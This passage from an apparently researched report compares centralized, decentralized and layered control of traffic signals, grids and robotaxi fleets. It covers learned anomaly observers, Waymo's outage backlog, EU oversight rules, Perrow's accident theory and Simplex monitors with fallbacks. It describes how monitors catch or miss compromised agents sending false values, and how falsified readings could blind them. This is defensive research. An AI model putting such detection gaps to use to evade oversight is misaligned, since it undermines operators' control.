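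*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) tests recovery most directly. A large and a small simulated agent had to pass through two gaps. For the first 100 rounds of training, both agents fitted through either gap, and teams learned the task whether their agents had identical or separate policies. Then one gap became too narrow for the large agent. Teams with separate policies learned to send the large agent to the wide gap, but teams with identical policies never did. The gap later widened, and when it narrowed again at round 900, teams with separate policies were unaffected, while those with identical policies did as badly as before.

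This shows that separate policies can retain a skill until it is needed. But the agents had already trained with that disturbance, and they differed in size, which made a single policy a poor fit from the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about how twenty similar junctions would handle a fault for the first time.

Other experiments found little need for variety. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) points out that agents sharing one policy can still act differently if they receive different inputs, such as an identification number. In its simulated game, the advantage of separate policies shrank as the agents sensed more of their surroundings. In *Resilient Federated LQR over Noisy and Lossy Uplinks via Scalar Communication* (2026), simulated vehicles shared one learned control rule. When the vehicles differed moderately, the shared rule kept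 every vehicle's control cost within 0.3 percent of the best it could achieve with its own rule.

*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared one policy with several specialists on tasks that have distinct phases. They performed about equally well when neighbouring phases needed the same behaviour, but the specialists did clearly better when the phases needed different behaviour. Making the single policy's network larger did not close the gap. For similar junctions, one policy may therefore perform almost as well as several in normal operation, so buyers will be tempted to use it everywhere.

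None of these experiments tests for a hidden flaw that all the copies share. Such a test could run two policies through the same 1,000 simulated days. If each fails on 50 days and the failures are independent, both should fail on only two or three of the same days. If they fail together on 40, the second policy adds little protection. Two policies trained in the same simulator may well fail together this often, because both learned from the same unrealistic traffic. The microgrid tests by Shereen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of controllers can share weaknesses too, since attacks developed against conventional controllers worked on learned ones.

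### The case against variety

Using two different policies or vendors makes it less likely that every site fails at once but more likely that some sites fail. For example, the same 30 sites could be split between two vendors, each with its own 0.5 percent chance of a shared cause of failure.

| | One vendor | Two vendors, 15 sites each |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 sites out from shared causes | 1 in 200 | 1 in 40,000 |
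| At least 15 sites out from shared causes | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| Average number of sites out from shared causes | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Two vendors are better than one if the service can survive on 15 sites but not on zero. If it collapses whenever 15 sites fail, the second vendor doubles the risk of collapse. The calculation also assumes that the vendors share nothing. If both products run on the same cloud service or use the same software library, a fault there could make both fail.

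Using different policies and products adds work at every stage. Five policies need five sets of fault tests instead of one, plus tests of the ten possible pairs, because a junction may react badly to a neighbour that behaves differently from itself. Each product also has its own passwords, updates and flaws, and the Polish attacker reached the heating plant through a different site. An operator with a small security staff may be able to protect one product well but not five.

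Repairs also take longer. Germany's solar upgrade fell behind schedule because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and inverter makers, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). The danger remained until enough systems had new settings.

Moving away from a dominant supplier can slow construction. In April 2026, the European Commission barred EU-funded projects from using inverters from countries it classes as high-risk, including China, S&P Global reports. The ban would affect at least 14 GW of new solar capacity, more than a fifth of the total, according to *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* (Abnett, Twidale and Chestney). The ban also doesn't guarantee a variety of suppliers, because buyers could all move to the same new one.

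The Iberian blackout is also evidence that varied settings don't always help. ENTSO-E lists differences in voltage regulation practices among the causes, and it wants Spain to adopt the voltage range that other European countries use. Germany, by contrast, had to vary its thresholds. A tester should therefore judge a mix of settings by the combined effect of all the devices.

Some shared causes can be removed cheaply, without buying a second product. Each site can have its own password, and updates can go to three of the 30 sites first, so that a bad update disables only those three. Restricting remote access also helps, because an attacker who breaks into a manufacturer's systems then cannot use them to switch off all its inverters. Lithuania has limited the remote control of inverters since May 2025 and extended the rules to existing installations a year later, according to the International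 Energy Agency (IEA). Some of those installations need new equipment or settings to comply.

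## Arranging human oversight

Human overseers need to be able to see what the controllers do, recognize when something is wrong, step in, and reconstruct events afterwards. Staff at the Polish heating plant failed only at the second task. They knew that a turbine had stopped and soon restarted it, but they mistook an attack for a contractor's error. Each architecture makes some of these tasks easier and others harder.

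| Ability | Centralized control | Decentralized control | Layered control |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what controllers do | One screen can show every command, if the central computer reports truthfully | Every site must send its own reports | The coordinator has a summary, but local actions may be missing from it |
| Tell that something is wrong | Staff can compare sites, but may rely on the faulty controller for their data | A program on site can learn what is normal there, but misses patterns across sites | Checks can run at both levels |
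| Step in | One command reaches all the equipment, unless the centre has crashed or an attacker holds it | Staff must reach each site separately | Staff can change the goals centrally and override single sites |
| Reconstruct events | One log with one clock, which an attacker can alter in one place | Many logs, whose clocks may disagree | Logs at both levels that somebody has to match |

Twenty signal cabinets can run their own lights and still send a copy of every reading and command to the traffic office. If the link fails, the office can no longer monitor the lights, but they keep working. A town that controls its lights centrally should also keep monitoring separate from control. If the monitoring screen runs on the computer that sets the lights, a crash of that computer stops the controller and prevents staff from seeing what it last did.

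### What an observer can detect

People can't read thousands of messages an hour, so they rely on an observer, a program that watches controllers for abnormal behaviour and reports it. An observer can watch the whole system or a single controller. It may have access to only part of the data, because a household may not want to share its power use with a central office.

Frost tested how both choices affect detection in a simulated neighbourhood of 20 agents, which run wind and solar units, batteries and household loads. The agents are conventional programs that exchange proposed schedules until they settle on a joint plan. Frost then made one agent send false power values in some of its messages. A central observer read the messages of all 20 agents, a local observer read those of one agent, and a group observer covered either all devices of one type or five agents picked at random. Each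 had one of four levels of access:

1. who sent each message, and when;
2. also the delays and the amount of traffic;
3. also the contents of the messages;
4. also the limits of the device, such as a battery's maximum power.

The observers were learned. Each was a neural network trained to reproduce normal messages, and it raised an alarm for any message that it reproduced badly. Frost scored them with a standard measure that combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and sensitivity $S$ (the share of false messages caught):

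$$F_1=\frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

The table gives the scores by the type of agent that sent the false values. A perfect observer scores 1. The "Traffic only" column uses the second level of access, and the other columns use the fourth.

| False values | Local, traffic only | Local, full access | Group of one device type, full access | Central, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, small | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
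| Generator, medium | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Generator, large | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Load, small | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Load, medium | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Load, large | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Battery, small | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Battery, medium | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Battery, large | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

No observer detected false values reliably without reading the messages. At the first two levels, the best score for any design was 0.44, and most were below 0.2. Reading message contents improved detection most, while knowing device limits usually added little. With message contents, the local observer scored highest in every row.

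Even so, it failed on small errors and on batteries. The "small" errors multiplied the true value by up to 20, but the result could still look ordinary because a wind unit's true value is often close to zero. False battery values are hard to detect because batteries both draw and supply power, and their simulated schedules were largely random. In an earlier study with more realistic battery data, Frost and colleagues detected false values well.

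The central observer did worse on large generator errors than on medium ones. Frost attributes this to the honest agents changing their own plans to fit the false values, so that the whole neighbourhood starts to behave unusually and the source is harder to identify.

The scores make the local observers look somewhat better than they are. For large load errors, the central observer caught 78 percent of the false messages and the local one 77 percent, and each wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the honest ones. Yet 51 percent of the central alarms were correct, against 90 percent of the local ones. With such similar error rates, the shares of correct alarms can differ this much only if false messages made up more of the local observer's test data. Frost scored the local observer that watched the captured agent. A real neighbourhood would also have 19 observers watching honest agents, and all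 their alarms would be false. If each of the 20 agents sends 2,000 messages and observers wrongly flag 1 percent, staff get roughly 400 false alarms under either design.

The local observer does have an advantage in other rows. For large generator errors, it caught every false message while the central one caught 34 percent, and both wrongly flagged messages at about the same rate. For large battery errors, the local observer again caught every false message, but only 26 percent of its alarms were correct. Staff will probably stop checking alarms if about three in four are false.

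An attacker who takes over a cabinet's computer can also switch off a local observer running on it, a weakness these tests leave out. The observer therefore needs its own hardware.

Central observers were sometimes better at noticing odd communication. In the earlier battery study, a captured agent sent its neighbours requests for power that it didn't need. Local observers detected this more effectively when the requests came every minute, but the central observer did better when they came every 15 minutes.

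Frost and Nieße therefore proposed a layered arrangement, in which local observers read the messages and a central one monitors only the traffic. This also keeps household data in the home. Frost found that merging the observers' verdicts into one score worked worse than using the local observer alone, which scored 0.52. Giving the central observer a quarter of the weight cut that to 0.36, and giving it half cut it to 0.28. The two worked better with separate jobs, so Frost had the central one use simple rules to check, for example, whether an agent had stopped answering or was sending messages too often.

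A second experiment imitated a real attack that shut units down one after another, until up to half had failed and were sending only zeros. Local observers scored 0.89 with 50 agents, 0.92 with 100 and 0.67 with 150, while central observers scored 0.70, 0.71 and 0.52. With 150 agents, half of the local alarms were false, so a detector tested at a pilot site may not work as well across a region.

### Removing an agent and replacing it

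Once an observer raises an alarm, a person or a system has to respond. Frost and Nieße had tested a central and a local response, and had described a layered one without testing it. Frost then compared all three. The actions were excluding the faulty agent and giving its task to another.

In the central version, one program sends every agent a new list of which agents communicate with each other, leaving out the faulty one. In the local version, the agent that detects the fault alerts its neighbours, which drop their links to the faulty agent and pass the alert on. In the layered version, the local program does the same and also alerts the central program, which then updates the list for every agent.

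The three responses did about equally well when the same actions were available. The quality of the agents' plans did not differ significantly between them (p-values from 0.11 to 0.96, where the usual cutoff is 0.05), though this doesn't prove the responses equal. With a failed unit, failed communication or delays, the plans stayed within their normal range even with no response, so there was little to improve. The shutdown attack was a harder test because, with no response, the 50 agents often failed to produce any plan. Any of the three responses returned the plans to the normal range.

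Centralized and decentralized systems differ in how they can respond to a compromised part. Suppose an attacker captures the program that runs a solar array while the panels and inverter still work. Excluding the program stops its false messages but also leaves the array out of the plan. Exclusion is enough if the array is dead, but a working array could be handed to another agent. A central program can do this because it knows every device's address. A neighbour can take over the array only if it knows what kind of device it is and how to reach it, as agents in the same wind farm might. Frost suggests a shared catalogue of tasks for neighbours that lack this knowledge.

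An attacker could also exploit automatic exclusion by having a captured agent report its honest neighbours as faulty. Frost recommends checking that an exclusion is justified, which is easier for a centre that collects several reports. By the logic of resilient averaging, a system that must tolerate $f$ captured agents should wait for reports from at least $f+1$ different agents before it excludes an agent.

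No people took part in these experiments. A person could approve each exclusion, and the delay would matter little if alarms came one at a time, but several may come at once.

### Robotaxis at 7,000 dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city while Waymo's robotaxis were on the road. Each car drives itself. A person at a remote centre gives advice only when a car asks for it, and the car can reject the advice.

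According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then paused its service, ordered the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

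According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator, and just over 800 of its cars entered the outage zone, so some cars stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City officials say that cars stalled during the backlog delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires.

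Reaching the company was also slow. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned the chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The cars' decentralized driving mostly worked. The weak point was the central confirmation step. Waymo says it added this step early on as a precaution and that the step had worked in smaller outages. The order to park came from the same centre. A single car could hardly have worked out that the fleet as a whole was in the way, so removing the centre would have removed the means of stopping the fleet as well as the bottleneck.

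Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suspects that the industry has poor systems for prioritizing cars' requests for remote advice when staff can't answer them all. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order of the answers mattered, and a first-come queue doesn't account for that. Smith also points out that a wider failure of wireless service would have cut the cars off from all remote advice and from the order to park. Smith proposes a minimum standard for what a car does while it waits, so that it doesn't simply pause in a traffic lane. Designers of signals and grids also have to decide what a system does while it waits for help when they choose a fallback controller.

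Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars don't need to send a request at each dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One message replaces thousands of requests, but it also creates a new common cause of failure, because a mistaken message would affect every car at once.

### A queue that feeds on itself

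As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 vehicles each need an answer 10 times an hour, each answer takes one minute, and 20 staff are on duty. Requests arrive at 500 × 10 = 5,000 an hour, and staff can answer 20 × 60 = 1,200. If requests kept coming at that rate, the backlog after an hour would be 3,800 requests, which would take the staff more than three hours to answer.

In practice the queue stops growing, because a car waiting at one junction can't get to the next and ask again. Staff release 20 cars a minute, so each of the 500 cars gets an answer once every 25 minutes. It spends 6 of those minutes driving, 1 being answered and 18 waiting. At any moment, about 120 cars are moving and 380 are standing in the street.

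With 140 cars, each would drive for 6 minutes and then wait 1 minute for an answer, so 120 would still be moving at any moment. The other 360 cars carry no extra passengers and only block the road. An operator in this position should therefore park most of the fleet as soon as the queue forms, rather than try to keep the service up until the power returns.

Reducing the number of requests works much better than hiring more staff. With 40 people, 240 cars would move and 260 would stand still. Keeping up with all 500 cars would take 72 people, even if requests came at regular intervals. If a fleet-wide notice cuts requests to one an hour per car, the original 20 staff can easily answer the 500 that arrive each hour.

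This example has more staff per vehicle than Waymo does. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43, compared with one for every 25 here. It is hard to judge the real margin from these ratios, because nobody outside the company knows how often the cars request help. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle developers for that figure, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

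Some controllers wait for a person's approval before they act. A grid agent might need a dispatcher's approval to disconnect customers, or a junction controller might need approval to hold a road on red. On an ordinary day the requests are unrelated and a small staff can handle them. In a storm every site sends requests at once, and the same staff may not keep up. A buyer should therefore test the approval step by triggering requests from all the sites together, and record what each site does while it waits.

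### Reconstructing events afterwards

After a failure, investigators need to find out what each controller received and why it acted as it did. For a hand-written rule, the readings and the rule are enough. For a learned policy, they also need the exact version that was running, the contents of its memory if it has one, and the random numbers it used if it makes random choices. They can then run the policy on the same inputs to check that it takes the same action, and change one input at a time to see which ones affected that action.

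Such records take little storage. If twenty junctions each record 100 numbers every 10 seconds, at 4 bytes per number, they produce about 69 megabytes a day.

Matching the records is harder, because each cabinet has its own clock. Suppose junction 1 releases a column of cars at 12:00:00, but its clock is a minute fast and logs the release at 12:01:00. The cars reach junction 2 at 12:00:36, and its clock is accurate. The combined log then shows the cars arriving 24 seconds before they left, and an investigator could conclude that junction 2's queue had some other cause. In the Iberian blackout, power plants disconnected within seconds of one another, so clocks there would have to agree to a fraction of a second. A centralized controller avoids the problem by using one clock for every entry. But an attacker who controls it can also rewrite the log, so a copy should go to a separate computer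 that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

A complete log helps a city only if the city can get it. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a judge reprimanded Waymo for at first refusing to disclose its number of stoppages, which the company claimed was a trade secret. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo still declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. A buyer of signal or grid controllers can avoid this by requiring access to the logs in the contract.

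### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit requirement for human oversight, but it doesn't yet apply to AI in infrastructure. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor them, understand their limits, override them and stop them safely. The Act also requires automatic logs. The high-risk list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

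These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new date for systems on that list is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) by the law firm Cooley. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, a category that could include a city's traffic signals.

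The duties won't reach every controller, either. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), not all AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk. Cooley explains that, under the amended definition, AI that only optimizes performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure endangers nobody. A program that only suggests traffic signal timings to an engineer might therefore be exempt, while one that sets the lights directly probably would not be. AI built into machinery, which may include warehouse robots, now falls mainly under separate machinery rules.

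Article 14 of the EU AI Act is easiest to apply to a single system, though it does not require a single control room. A person can stop one central controller with one button. If twenty cabinets have each learned their own policy, the wording is open to dispute on whether they count as one system or twenty, and whether twenty separate buttons would comply. Either way, a buyer of a decentralized design should ask for a way to stop all the controllers at once.

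The main advice from security agencies is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued the document on 3 December 2025 with the NSA (2025), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises operators to keep people overseeing the AI, build in ways of failing safely, and include AI in their incident plans. The guidance is voluntary.

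The advice is for the owners and operators of infrastructure, so it assumes that some organization is responsible, but not that a single controller runs the system. It suits a utility with a thousand decentralized devices of its own, but suits rooftop solar power much less well, because thousands of households own the inverters and the manufacturer may be the only party able to reach them all.

North America's grid rules assume a control centre. NERC's reliability standard EOP-008 requires the organizations that run the grid to have backup facilities or equivalent arrangements, and to be able to switch to them within two hours of losing the main centre. Other NERC standards require certified operators in the positions that run the grid in real time. These rules apply whatever software the centre uses. A backup centre protects against the loss of a building or its computers, but if both centres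 run the same learned controller, they could share its flaws.

The San Francisco outage shows why California has gone furthest toward requiring a central point of command. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can send an autonomous vehicle company an electronic order to clear an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Companies must also answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and report system failures and immobilized vehicles. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

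A fleet whose cars could take orders only one at a time could not meet this rule. At one minute per car, 20 staff could redirect only 40 cars in the two minutes allowed, but more than 800 entered the outage zone that day. The company therefore needs a channel that reaches every car at once, and an attacker who captures it can stop or misdirect the whole fleet. Each car can still control its own driving, but the stop command has to be central, and it needs at least as much protection as a central controller would.

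## Choosing and combining the two architectures

A robotaxi fleet combines both architectures if its cars drive themselves but obey a central order to clear an area. Sociologists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether organizations can safely combine central and local control. Their dispute also applies to software, because it concerns which part of a system should decide when something goes wrong.

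### Perrow's dilemma

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents based on two properties of a system, which he published in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a tightly coupled system, processes can't wait, steps must come in a fixed order, and there is little slack, so failures spread quickly. In a complex system, parts share connections, affect one another in loops, and can be observed only indirectly, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

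Perrow argues in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that tight coupling requires central authority, because events move fast and only those at the top have a complete view. He argues that complexity instead requires local authority, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. A system with both properties would need to be centralized and decentralized at once, which Perrow calls "difficult, and perhaps impossible".

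High-reliability researchers, who study organizations with good safety records, replied that who has authority can change with the situation. La Porte and Consolini (1991) gave the example of an aircraft carrier, where orders normally come down a chain of command but even the lowest-ranked sailor can abort a landing.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the carrier example but not the general lesson. The sailor can only move the situation toward a safe state, and doing so conflicts with nothing nearby because carriers usually operate away from other traffic. A pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport escapes one danger but may come too close to a plane taking off on a crossing runway. The pilot can't see that risk, so the airport has to remove it by changing its procedures or runways. Carriers and air traffic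 control are also loosely coupled by design, since controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes well apart, so they are poor evidence that a tightly coupled system can shift authority safely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) warn in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that uncoordinated local decisions have led to major accidents.

Leveson and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because engineers largely choose how tightly coupled a design is. A road with room for a longer queue, or a district with its own battery, leaves more time to respond. Looser coupling usually makes a system somewhat less efficient, but it also makes the choice between central and local control matter less.

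In software, authority is the rule a piece of equipment uses to choose which command to carry out. Shifting authority means changing where the equipment accepts commands from. The change can take milliseconds, but it happens only under conditions that an engineer specified or that training covered, whereas a sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing for a reason that nobody listed.

The carrier's one-way rule still transfers well. A local controller can have unconditional power to put its equipment into a safe state if that state is also safe for neighbouring equipment. Stopping a warehouse robot usually meets this condition, but disconnecting the Spanish power plants at high voltage did not, because each disconnection raised the voltage for the others.

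Where no state is safe for everyone, Leveson and colleagues recommend planning the emergency response for the whole system and training people to carry it out locally. The equivalent for automated devices is to simulate them all together, choose a response that works for the group, and install it in each device. Germany did roughly this when it replaced the single cut-off for solar inverters with a gradual reduction in output.

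### A local layer that is safe alone

A layered design should start with local controllers that keep the equipment safe when they lose outside communication, as happened when Polish wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid companies.

*Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees* (Abdirash and Cui, 2025) presents such a layer for a small direct-current grid, where voltage can change within milliseconds. The controllers are conventional rather than learned, and each uses its own measurements without exchanging messages. Abdirash and Cui tested the design only in simulation. Their review of earlier methods lists stability guarantees for a centralized reinforcement learning design but none for a decentralized one, which is a reason to keep learned policies out of the bottom layer for now.

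Their controllers stay within safe limits by means of a control barrier function. Let $h$ be the distance from the present state to the limit. A simple form of the rule is

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes and $\alpha$ is a chosen constant. The closer the system is to its limit, the more slowly it may approach. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per minute. At 80 megawatts the flow may rise by up to 10 megawatts a minute, at 96 by up to 2, and at 100 it may not rise at all.

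The same rule can serve as a safety filter, a program that changes another controller's command as little as possible to keep it within limits. If a learned controller commands a rise of 6 megawatts a minute when the line is at 96, the filter reduces this to 2. The learned controller keeps running the system and may never need replacing.

### A coordinator with limited powers

The next layer up is a coordinator that improves on what the local controllers achieve alone. It should adjust their settings but leave direct control of the equipment to them. In the town with twenty junctions, the office computer could propose the length of each green light, while the cabinet at each junction accepts only values between 15 and 60 seconds and changes of at most 5 seconds per cycle. Each setting should also expire, so that a cabinet that receives nothing from the office for ten minutes returns to its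 own default.

These limits cap the harm that a faulty or compromised coordinator can do, but a limit that prevents harm at one junction may not prevent it when twenty junctions are affected together. A tester should search for the worst combination of permitted settings across the whole town and measure how much service remains. Tighter limits make that worst case less severe, but they leave the coordinator less room to help on an ordinary day.

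A coordinator and the local layer can also work against each other. A microgrid's central program may schedule a battery to charge while power is cheap, and local controllers that divide extra demand in proportion to capacity may force it to discharge. The microgrid design by Ding and colleagues avoids this by dividing extra demand in proportion to the central schedule. Suppose the schedule has a generator producing 60 kilowatts and a battery charging at 30, and demand rises by 9. The generator adds 6 and the battery charges at 27, so each changes by 10 percent. A unit that reaches a strict output limit stops taking a share of further increases, and the others cover the shortfall.

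The coordinator should also wait for the local layer to settle before changing a setting again. If the coordinator changes a queue's setting every ten seconds but the queue takes two minutes to respond, the coordinator will keep correcting for a problem that it has already solved.

Steenhoff's (2025) master's thesis at Delft, *Distributed Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Load Frequency Control*, gives the clearest measurements of what a learned coordinator adds. The task is to hold the frequency steady in a simulated European grid, with one area for each country. A local controller in each area uses model predictive control and keeps its area stable on its own. A learned layer then adds a correction to each local command. This also makes training easier, because the learned layer only has to learn small improvements. An agent that had to learn everything would find it hard to start,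 since the simulated grid is unstable without control.

Steenhoff measured how much of the gap between purely local control and optimal central control each design closed.

| Learned layer | Four areas | Six areas |
|---|---|---|
| One central agent | 69.0% | 76.3% |
| One agent per area, each with partial information | 49.5% | 87.3% |

If optimal central control cost 100 and local control cost 120, closing 69 percent of the gap would lower the cost to about 106. Neither design quite matched a conventional distributed method in which the areas negotiate at every step, but that method needed at least 15 times as much computing. The central agent did better with four areas and the separate agents did better with six, so the results don't show which kind of coordinator to choose.

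These comparisons cover at most six of the 26 countries in the full model, with nothing broken. The learned layer also adds a correction directly to the commands, so a buyer of such a design should cap the size of the correction to keep a bad one from overwhelming the local controller. Neither de Mol and colleagues' coordinator nor Fabrizio and colleagues' manager has an independent local layer like this beneath it.

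### Handing over to a fallback

Even a learned controller with limited powers can behave badly within its limits. The usual protection is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which is in charge. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on critical equipment and to update software while the equipment ran. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. For example, a traffic timer that can't coordinate signals along a main road is still an adequate fallback if it keeps every approach moving.

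The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), which gives each agent its own monitor and fallback, calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from there on. Suppose a warehouse robot moves toward a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot travels 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must hand over to the fallback while at least 2.2 metres remain.

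Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, worked this out for a simulated microgrid. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar inverter, and a conventional controller stood by as the fallback. The voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. Every 3.2 milliseconds the monitor handed over if

$$\hat h(x,u)-\lambda(u)\le 0$$

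Here $h$ is a function that is positive only where the fallback can keep the system safe, $\hat h(x,u)$ is its predicted value one step ahead if the network's command $u$ is carried out in state $x$, and $\lambda(u)$ is the largest possible error in that prediction. The monitor also handed control to the fallback if a variable came within one step of its operating limits.

To test the monitor, Damare and colleagues substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor took over at 492.1 volts on average, about three time steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded the 494.4-volt limit. It also took over in time when they altered the network's inputs to provoke unsafe commands. It never took over in 100 ordinary runs of each of three grid configurations. Unnecessary takeovers would have slowed control, because the fallback took 102 to 116 milliseconds to bring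 the voltage to its target, compared with 68 to 81 for the network.

The learned controller ran on a computer off campus, and the round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than one control step. The monitor and the fallback ran inside the grid simulator and had no such delay. Real installations should also keep the monitor and fallback on site, even if the learned controller is central. The guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the equipment and on true readings, since a monitor that takes its voltage from a falsified meter cannot detect the danger.

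Some systems are too complicated for engineers to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, simulated groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though their neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

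### Handing back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the original Simplex architecture, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over. That rule would work badly for a town, since a single alarm would leave it on timers until an engineer intervened. Phan and colleagues added a rule for switching back and retrained the learned controller while the fallback was in charge. Retraining should make the same mistake less likely, but the policy in operation is then no longer the one the buyer tested. A cautious buyer would retrain a copy and repeat the approval tests before installing it.

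Damare and colleagues hand control back when

$$h(x)\ge m\,\eta\,|\dot h(x)|$$

where $\eta$ is the length of a step and $m$ is a number greater than 1. With $m=10$, the state must be at least ten steps from the edge at its present speed. A similar condition covers the operating limits.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) used a waiting time instead. The delivery robot in the study had to stay within 1 metre of a planned sidewalk path. After each handover, the fallback kept control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle in simulations. The researchers tested a fully trained controller and one whose training they had cut short. The table gives the results on a simulated track with sharp turns.

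| Controller | Furthest from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained, with fallback | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Partly trained, alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Partly trained, with fallback | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |

The fallback kept both learned controllers within the limit, but the robot was no faster than if it had used the fallback throughout. The 12.45-second wait probably explains this, because the robot covers about 6 metres in that time at 0.5 metres per second, and the straight stretches were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. On a gently curving track the fully trained controller kept its full speed, apparently because the monitor rarely had to intervene.

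The safety margin was also thinner than expected. Jäger and colleagues ran 1,190,700 simulations of the fallback and predicted a deviation of at most 0.68 metres, but the robot deviated by 0.94 metres. The simulations had not covered turns as sharp as those on the track. A buyer should therefore ask which conditions the calculation of the safe region left out, and measure how often the learned controller is in charge. If it rarely is, the fallback alone would be simpler and nearly as good.

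### How the switching itself fails

Added safeguards can cause accidents themselves. Perrow makes this point in general, and the publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system contributed to the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues describe the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt. A monitor and a fallback are also added parts, and they can fail in at least four ways.

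**False switching.** A monitor may hand over control when nothing is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander was lost to this kind of mistake. Leveson and colleagues explain that its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. The software treated these as a sign of landing and shut down the engines too early, even though every part worked as specified.

False handovers to a good fallback are much less harmful, but they can be frequent. If a monitor checks every second and wrongly triggers a handover once in 10,000 checks, it causes nearly nine false handovers a day. If each lasts ten minutes, the site spends 6 percent of its time on the fallback.

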